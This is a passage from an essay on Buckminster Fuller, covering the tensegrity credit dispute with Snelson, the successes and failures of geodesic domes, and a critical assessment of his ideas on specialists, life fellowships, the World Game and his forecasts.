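Snelson (1990), in *From Kenneth Snelson to R. Motro*, a letter to an engineering journal, explains how he developed the design. At home in Oregon in the winter after his first summer with Fuller, he was making small sculptures that swayed when he touched them. He replaced the hinges with threads, then added more threads until the movement stopped. He ended up with two plywood X shapes, one suspended above the other by taut line alone. He sent Fuller photographs and took the model to Black Mountain in 1949, where Fuller asked to keep it.

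The next day Fuller told Snelson that the X was the wrong shape and that the struts should point from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners. Snelson bought curtain rods in Asheville and built that version, and Fuller had himself photographed holding it. In January 1951 Fuller published a picture of the structure in Architectural Forum without mentioning Snelson. When Snelson later asked why Fuller never credited him in print, Fuller replied, "Ken, old man, you can afford to remain anonymous for a while."

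Snelson finally got public credit in 1959. The Museum of Modern Art in New York was exhibiting a 36-foot tensegrity mast under Fuller's name, and Snelson asked whether his own name would appear. Fuller's assistant suggested going to the curator, who changed the label. The museum's *Structures by Buckminster Fuller* (1959) says that Snelson "first discovered" the principle and that the mast used a different arrangement of parts.

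Fuller had some part in the discovery. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Tensegrity* quotes Snelson as saying that he began thinking about such a structure while Fuller was talking about tension and compression. Snelson also conceded that Fuller never explicitly said he had invented it, though Fuller did call it "my tensegrity". By Snelson's account, Fuller wrote to him in December 1949 that an art audience would not have understood the work as Fuller did, and that the world would long remember Snelson's name. That letter and the museum label leave little doubt that the first model was Snelson's. Fuller contributed the lectures, the tetrahedral version and the name. The Latvian artist Kārlis Johansons appears to have exhibited a similar structure in 1921, so neither man may have been the first to make one.

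### Where domes worked

In 1952 Ford became the first industrial company to license the dome, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Ford wanted to roof the 93-foot courtyard of its Rotunda building near Detroit in time for its fiftieth anniversary the following June. The walls could not carry an ordinary dome. How Products Are Made's *Geodesic Dome* reports that Fuller's weighed 95 per cent less and took three months to design and build. His workers hung the frame from a temporary mast, turning and raising it as they added each section, then lowered it onto the building. The same source gives 12,000 aluminium struts, weighing 3,750 pounds in total, but The New York Review of Books gives 20,000.

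The armed forces wanted buildings they could move quickly. From 1954 the US Marines tested domes that a helicopter could carry, and flew a 30-foot-wide dome at 50 knots. Marines with no training put up a magnesium dome of the same size in 135 minutes. Arctic radar stations needed shelters that could withstand high winds and had no columns in the antenna's way. In 1956 builders put up 21 domes in Canada for the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of stations for detecting Soviet bombers. Fuller also showed domes abroad, including at the 1954 Milan Triennale, a design exhibition. Dwell puts the number of domes worldwide at more than 300,000 but does not explain who counted them.

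The best-known dome is the US pavilion at Expo 67, the world's fair in Montreal. It was about 250 feet across and 200 feet high, with two layers of steel struts and a skin of clear acrylic. Fuller designed it with the firm Geometrics and Shoji Sadao, who had helped build the museum's tensegrity mast, although people often call it Fuller's building. Another firm, Cambridge Seven Associates, designed the interior. Fuller had wanted the skin to regulate heat much as human skin does, but the movable shades meant to do this never worked properly.

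On 20 May 1976 welders repairing the pavilion set fire to the acrylic, which burned away and left the steel standing. The Ford Rotunda had burned down in 1962 while workers were sealing leaks in its roof with tar. In both buildings the problems began with the covering, and the geometry of the frame was sound. Since 1995 Montreal's dome has housed a museum in separate buildings inside the open frame.

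In 1960 Fuller proposed a dome over part of Manhattan, arguing that it would save the city money on snow removal, but nobody tried to build it.

### Where they did not

Fuller had hoped that domes would ease the postwar housing shortage. In 1960 he moved into one in Carbondale, Illinois, where he was teaching at Southern Illinois University. Workers put up its shell of 60 plywood panels in a day while he lectured them. According to The New Republic, electricians and plumbers then spent months trying to fit out a house without conventional angles. Rain came through the seams until Fuller covered the dome with shingles. His wife, Anne, tried to hang pictures, but they dangled away from the curved walls. The New York Review of Books reports that neighbourhood children climbed on the roof and that Fuller threw pebbles to chase them off. The couple lived there until 1971.

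Many of these problems follow from the shape. Covering the 5-metre dome in the example above with triangular panels creates about 159 metres of seams, more than a metre for every square metre of shell. The sun heats one side at a time, so the seams move every day, and water drains slowly from those near the top because they are almost flat. The advantage in volume is also less useful than it looks. The room is 5 metres high in the middle, but about a sixth of the floor, around the edge, has less than 2 metres of headroom. Cutting triangles from rectangular plywood sheets wastes some of the wood, and a straight sofa leaves a gap against a round wall.

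Two of the main promoters of domes later changed their minds. Lloyd Kahn spent five years building them and wrote the standard manual for amateurs. He says in *Buckminster Fuller Did Not Invent the "Geodesic Dome"* that *Domebook 2* sold 160,000 copies before he took it out of print, because he had realised that domes "didn't work as homes". Stewart Brand, who had recommended domes in his Whole Earth Catalog, wrote in 1994 that the inside was one big room that nobody could divide up, and that "domes couldn't grow or adapt".

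Kahn is careless about Fuller's history. He dates the patent to 1955 and says Fuller's daughter Alexandra was in a car crash that happened more than a decade after her death. But he is more reliable about living in domes, because he built them and had reason to defend his own book. J. Baldwin, a former student of Fuller's, insisted that a properly designed dome doesn't have to leak. He may have been right, since shingles or a one-piece shell can keep out the rain, but neither makes the rooms easier to divide or the house easier to extend.

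### The carbon molecule

In 1985 the chemists Robert Curl, Harold Kroto and Richard Smalley fired a laser at graphite and found unusually stable clusters of carbon atoms. They guessed that the atoms formed a closed cage like one of Fuller's domes. Kroto had visited the Montreal pavilion, and they named the molecule buckminsterfullerene. Later tests confirmed the shape, and the three shared a Nobel Prize in 1996. The molecule's 60 atoms sit at the corners of a solid with 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons. Peña Fernández-Serrano and Calvo López found that Bauersfeld had described the same solid in a notebook in April 1919, while working out where to put the lenses on his projector.

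## What did Fuller teach about specialists, automation and scarcity?

After his domes made him famous, Fuller could earn his living by giving talks. From the late 1950s, he told audiences around the world that specialists could not understand the whole they were part of, and that machines should take over their work. He also said there could be enough of everything for everyone if people designed things better.

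### The travelling professor

Southern Illinois University, in Carbondale, gave Fuller a salary and a base. Cohen and Cohen explain how he got there in *A Man Called Bucky*. Harold Cohen founded the university's design department in 1955, and his wife, Mary, edited Fuller's writing. After a fire destroyed Fuller's New York apartment, Harold Cohen spoke to the university's president, who became one of Fuller's main supporters. In the summer of 1956, Fuller taught all nine of the department's students eight hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

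Southern Illinois University Carbondale's *R. Buckminster Fuller* dates his time there from 1956 to 1971, but The Times' obituary, *R Buckminster Fuller*, gives 1959 to 1975. Time also dates his research professorship to 1959, at $12,000 a year, so he probably began as a visiting teacher and got the permanent post three years later. The Cohens remember him staying four to six months a year. Time reported in 1964 that he was there no more than a couple of months and saw students only when he felt like it. A former student's memoir in SIU Design's *Design at Southern Illinois University* supports Time's account. The student had hoped for assignments and grades from Fuller, but mostly followed him through rumours and magazines.

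Fuller spent the rest of the year travelling to give lectures, for $1,000 each. Invention & Technology reports that he spoke at more than 500 colleges and universities. The lectures rarely lasted less than four hours. The Cohens describe one in Chicago in 1947 that began at nine in the morning and ended after ten at night, with breaks for meals, and brought the whole audience to its feet. Mary Cohen found the first three hours of a seven-hour lecture thrilling, but after that the wooden chair and Fuller's long words became too much for her.

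According to The New Republic, people who hired Fuller at universities warned one another that he was no teacher, but The Times suggested that education was perhaps his greatest contribution. Both judgements make sense, because Fuller's lectures could get students excited about a subject, but he was seldom around to help them learn it.

Fuller gave the longest version of his ideas in 42 hours of lectures, recorded over the last two weeks of January 1975. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Everything I Know* (2022) reproduces the transcript. About 26 hours in, he told his listeners he had used no notes.

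### The books

Fuller's first book, *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938), took its title from a calculation that the world's people, standing on one another's shoulders, would reach the Moon nine times. The book introduced the word "ephemeralization" for technology's tendency to do more with less material, energy and time. William Marias Malisoff wrote in his review for The New York Times that Fuller had "sound knowledge of one thing and mere opinion on a thousand things".

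According to Cohen and Cohen, the director of the university press and the academic vice-president thought Fuller's writing was incomprehensible and neither English nor poetry. The university's president overruled them and paid for his next books, *Education Automation* (1962) and *No More Secondhand God* (1963). *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969) is much shorter than his later books and gives the clearest account of his social ideas.

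Fuller set out his geometry in *Synergetics* (1975). He defined synergy as behaviour of a whole system that nobody could predict by studying its parts separately. His geometry starts with twelve balls, the most that fit around a central ball of the same size. Their centres mark the corners of a solid with eight triangular faces and six square ones, which mathematicians already called the cuboctahedron and which is probably the solid behind his wartime map. Each corner is as far from the centre as from its nearest neighbours, so Fuller pictured the outward push and the pull around the edges as balanced, and named the solid the "vector equilibrium". If more balls are added around the outside in the same pattern, the *n*th layer contains 10*n*² + 2 of them, which is also the number of corners on a full geodesic sphere of frequency *n*.

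Fuller returned to his social ideas at greater length in *Critical Path* (1981), written with help from Kiyoshi Kuromiya. The book includes a speculative prehistory of humanity, a chapter on his self-discipline and another on the World Game, his planning exercise for the whole planet.

### The case against specialists

In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, Fuller argued that children are curious about everything until schools train them for narrow jobs. Birds and fish are born specialists, he wrote, but people can put on wings or diving gear and take them off again. He compared the Earth to a spaceship without an instruction book, whose passengers had to work out how the whole machine ran. He argued that specialists who each looked after one part could not do this.

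He also claimed that specialisation leads to extinction. In his example, marsh birds grew longer beaks over the generations as the water sank, until they were too heavy to fly and died in a fire. He said that two scientists at the same conference had separately found that overspecialisation caused extinction, one in animal species and the other in human tribes. He named neither the bird nor the scientists, so readers cannot check either account.

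Fuller's better argument was based on synergy. If a whole behaves in ways that studying its parts separately does not show, adding up the specialists' reports will leave something out, so somebody has to study how the parts interact. Fuller called this person a comprehensivist. The comprehensivist starts with the universe, the largest system, divides it in two, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Twenty divisions are enough to pick one possibility out of about a million. Fuller defined comprehension as finding all the relationships between the items that remain.

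*N* items form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten items have 45 relationships and a thousand have 499,500. That is a strong reason to divide the work among specialists. The halving method also requires specialists, because somebody must know enough about the discarded half to be sure the answer is not in it. Fuller's argument supports having some comprehensivists, but it does not show that a society could do without specialists.

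To explain why people specialise, Fuller told a story about the "Great Pirates", seafarers who secretly ruled the world because they alone knew that the oceans connected it. To keep clever people from replacing them, the pirates told the local kings, who were their puppets, to make one bright young man the royal historian and another the royal treasurer, and to threaten any who did not mind his own business. Fuller said this was how schools began. In his account, the First World War ended the pirates' power because they had always trusted their own senses and could not see radio waves or judge the new alloys, and they were extinct by the crash of 1929.

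Fuller insisted that he was not being facetious, and he told much the same story in a broadcast, MPR's *Buckminster Fuller on global resources* (1972). He cited no documents for it and said so little is known about the pirates because they were secretive, so missing evidence could never count against him. The history is poor where dates are available. He placed the second law of thermodynamics before Thomas Malthus's warning that population would outgrow food, but physicists formulated the law about half a century after Malthus published his essay in 1798. The story is better read as a fable about rulers who keep knowledge in separate compartments.

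Fuller thought that specialists were already being forced back together. During the Second World War, he wrote, biologists, chemists and physicists in Washington discovered that they were all studying the same atoms and molecules, and began to invent titles such as "biochemist". The overlap was real, but it was older than he thought (the Biochemical Journal first appeared in 1906), and biochemists are still specialists.

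### Why there could be enough

Fuller thought the root of war was the belief that there was not enough to keep everyone alive, and he blamed the pirates for that belief. In reply, he redefined wealth as energy and know-how, measured by how many people a society could keep alive and for how many days ahead. Physicists had shown that energy cannot be destroyed, and Fuller argued that know-how can only grow, because even a failed experiment teaches something. He concluded that wealth can only increase.

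The step about energy is wrong as it stands. When a power station burns coal, the energy still exists afterwards, but most of it soon spreads so thinly as heat that it can't drive another engine. Fuller accepted this elsewhere in the book. He compared fossil fuels to a car's battery, which should only start the engine, and wanted industry to run on sunlight, wind, tides and falling water. His conclusion is more reasonable for a society that runs on these sources and keeps its knowledge.

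The practical half of the argument was ephemeralization. If engineers kept getting more use from each pound of metal, a fixed stock could serve more people, much as his dome covered a floor with a fraction of the usual weight. Fuller wrote that the share of humanity living in health and comfort had risen from less than 1 per cent in 1900 to 44 per cent in the late 1960s, although the amount of metal per person had fallen. He gave no source for the figures and did not define comfort. The general trend is believable, but more efficient production does not determine who gets the products. It can also make them so cheap that people buy more, which uses up the material saved.

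### Automation and the life fellowship

Fuller expected the computer to replace people as specialists "altogether". It could sort pink from blue day and night without tiring, and he thought being replaced would push people back to the broad thinking they were born for. Workers feared losing their wages to automation, so trade unions delayed it. Fuller took "earning a living" to mean earning the right to live, and he thought a society with enough for everyone had no reason to require this.

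He therefore proposed to give everyone who was or became unemployed a life fellowship, to do research and development or simply to think. Some would go fishing, which he considered a good way to think clearly. For every 100,000 fellows, he wrote, one would probably make a breakthrough that more than paid for the other 99,999. His precedent was the GI Bill, which sent American veterans to college after the Second World War when there were too few jobs for them. He credited it with creating billions of dollars of new wealth.

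Fuller used a different ratio in *The New York Magazine Environmental Teach-In*, a feature by Barlow, Fuller and Ehrlich in New York magazine on 30 March 1970. He said that "one in ten thousand of us" could make a breakthrough capable of supporting all the rest, while society kept inventing useless jobs, such as inspectors of inspectors. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had warned of a population disaster, also wanted people to work less, but he thought they should do so by consuming less. A third version appears in Carrier, in *Artifacts of Buckminster Fuller*, where one person with a better strain of rice or an improved transistor can support the next 1,000 people, "or even 100,000".

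The ratios of 1969 and 1970 could both be true if one person in 10,000 was capable of a breakthrough and only one in 100,000 actually made it, though Fuller did not say this. They are best read as illustrations, because he derived neither number and was careless with figures elsewhere in the same book. He described $3 billion as one three-hundredth of 1 per cent of $10 trillion, when it is three hundredths of 1 per cent, nine times as much.

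The difference changes how much a breakthrough must be worth to pay for the fellowships. If one fellow in *N* makes a breakthrough and each fellowship costs *c* dollars a year, the breakthrough has to be worth *N* × *c* dollars for every year the fellowships last. At $3,000 a year, a quarter of Fuller's university salary, that is $30 million for 10,000 fellows and $300 million for 100,000. A new kind of rice or transistor could well be worth $300 million a year to its users, but the fellowship fund would receive that money only if a government taxed it or the fund owned the patent.

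Breakthroughs also seem unlikely to come at a steady rate from people whom nobody had selected or trained. The transistor came from physicists at Bell Laboratories, who had expensive equipment and years of specialised education. The GI Bill is better evidence for Fuller, since it paid millions of ordinary people to learn. But it paid for a few years of courses, not lifelong support, and the postwar boom had many other causes.

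### Computers, politics and the World Game

Fuller thought politicians could agree on all this by deferring to computers rather than by arguing. He wrote that no leader could risk giving way to an opponent, but all of them could give way to a computer without losing face, because its answers would be "utterly impersonal". He pointed out that airline passengers already trusted computers to land them in fog.

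But aircraft passengers have all chosen the same destination, whereas political opponents often disagree about their goals. A computer can work out how to reach a goal, but if one country wants cheap copper and another depends on selling it, somebody must first decide how much each country's interest counts.

Fuller put his method into practice through the World Game. The game first needed a worldwide inventory of resources, which Time in 1964 called the project dearest to him. He recruited the International Union of Architects to help, and from 1965 the university published the results in volumes he prepared with John and Magda McHale. He described the game in a 1969 article that appears in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Articles by Fuller*.

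Under the rules, which the Cohens quote from *Critical Path*, each player or team uses the inventory of resources, trends and human needs to form a theory of how to make the world work for everyone. The team announces its programme in advance and plays it through to the end, with or without competitors. The aim is to find ways for everybody to enjoy the whole Earth without interfering with anyone else or gaining at another person's expense.

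An exercise like this can usefully test whether the world has enough material and energy to meet a given need with known technology. If it does not, no political agreement will help. But under these rules nobody has to play a mine owner who refuses to sell, or a government that distrusts its neighbour, so a successful plan would show that plenty was physically possible but not how to get people to accept the plan.

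### Politics, ownership and what people want

The New Republic's reviewer similarly criticises Fuller's whole outlook, saying that he misunderstood politics and often ignored what other people wanted. He seemed to assume that everyone would like to live as he did, in a light dome, flying around the world. He thought that racism was being "swiftly eradicated" and that foreign agents must be influencing Vietnam War protesters. According to the review, he also had little respect for unions and got students to build his prototypes without pay. In his own writing, however, he credited the labour movement with winning the wages that made mass production possible.

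Fuller's best reply is that he avoided politics on purpose. In a letter to Snelson in December 1949, which the Cohens quote, he said the world needed "not all reform but new form". He expected people to drop a bad arrangement once somebody built a better one, so he thought designers should make harmful businesses obsolete instead of attacking them. The technology investor Tunguz thinks events have proved Fuller right, and that the founders of technology companies are the "comprehensive designers" he had in mind. But Fuller's designers were supposed to coordinate the world's resources for everyone's benefit, while a company has to answer to its owners.

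Fuller's plan required political changes as well as new products, which can sometimes change society without anyone winning an election. He wrote in *Operating Manual* that there could be enough for all only if national borders disappeared, and in *Critical Path* he called for abolishing every sovereign nation. Life fellowships would need a law and a budget. These are among the most difficult political changes anyone could propose, and the only means he offered for achieving them were education, better design and trust in computers.

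His treatment of ownership has the same weakness. He had owned 54 cars and decided never to buy another, because he kept leaving them at airports and renting was easier. He took this as a sign that possession was becoming obsolete, but a rented car still has an owner who sets the price. The fellowships are a partial answer to his critics on what people want, since the fellows would be free to stay at home and fish.

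Fuller believed a careful forecaster could see about 25 years ahead, and said the events he had predicted in 1927 had happened on schedule. He did not list those predictions in *Operating Manual*, but he put dates on several new ones.

| Forecast in 1969 | Date he set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life fellowships for the unemployed | Within a decade, with "no doubt about it" | No country had introduced them by 1979 |
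| An industrial economy everywhere | 1985 | Much of Africa and South Asia still lived mainly by farming |
| Falling birth rates, with longer lives as the only cause of population growth | 1985 | Birth rates fell in most regions, but births still added far more people than longer lives did |
| Either human extinction or a world where people freely choose how to spend 99.9 per cent of their waking hours | The twenty-first century | Neither |

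Fuller deserves some credit for his forecast about the birth rate, because he called the population explosion a myth when many experts feared it would get worse. His failed forecasts mostly depended on governments acting quickly, and his critics would have expected him to be wrong about that. The New Republic also credits him with foresight about remote work and schooling, but those forecasts had no deadline, which made them much easier to get right.

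### Honours and death

Fuller never trained as an architect, but he received the Royal Gold Medal of the Royal Institute of British Architects in 1968, and the American Institute of Architects lists him as its 1970 Gold Medal winner (AIA, *Gold Medal*). Harvard, which had dismissed him twice, made him its Charles Eliot Norton Professor of Poetry for 1961–62. On 23 February 1983 President Reagan awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. The citation (Reagan Library, 1983) listed tensegrity structures among his "inventions and discoveries" and did not mention Snelson. Fuller died in Los Angeles on 1 July 1983, aged 87. According to Mount Auburn Cemetery's *R. Buckminster Fuller (1895-1983)* (2011), he had a heart attack at the hospital bedside of his wife, Anne, who was unconscious after surgery. She died two days later, and their family buried them together at Mount Auburn, in Cambridge,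 Massachusetts.
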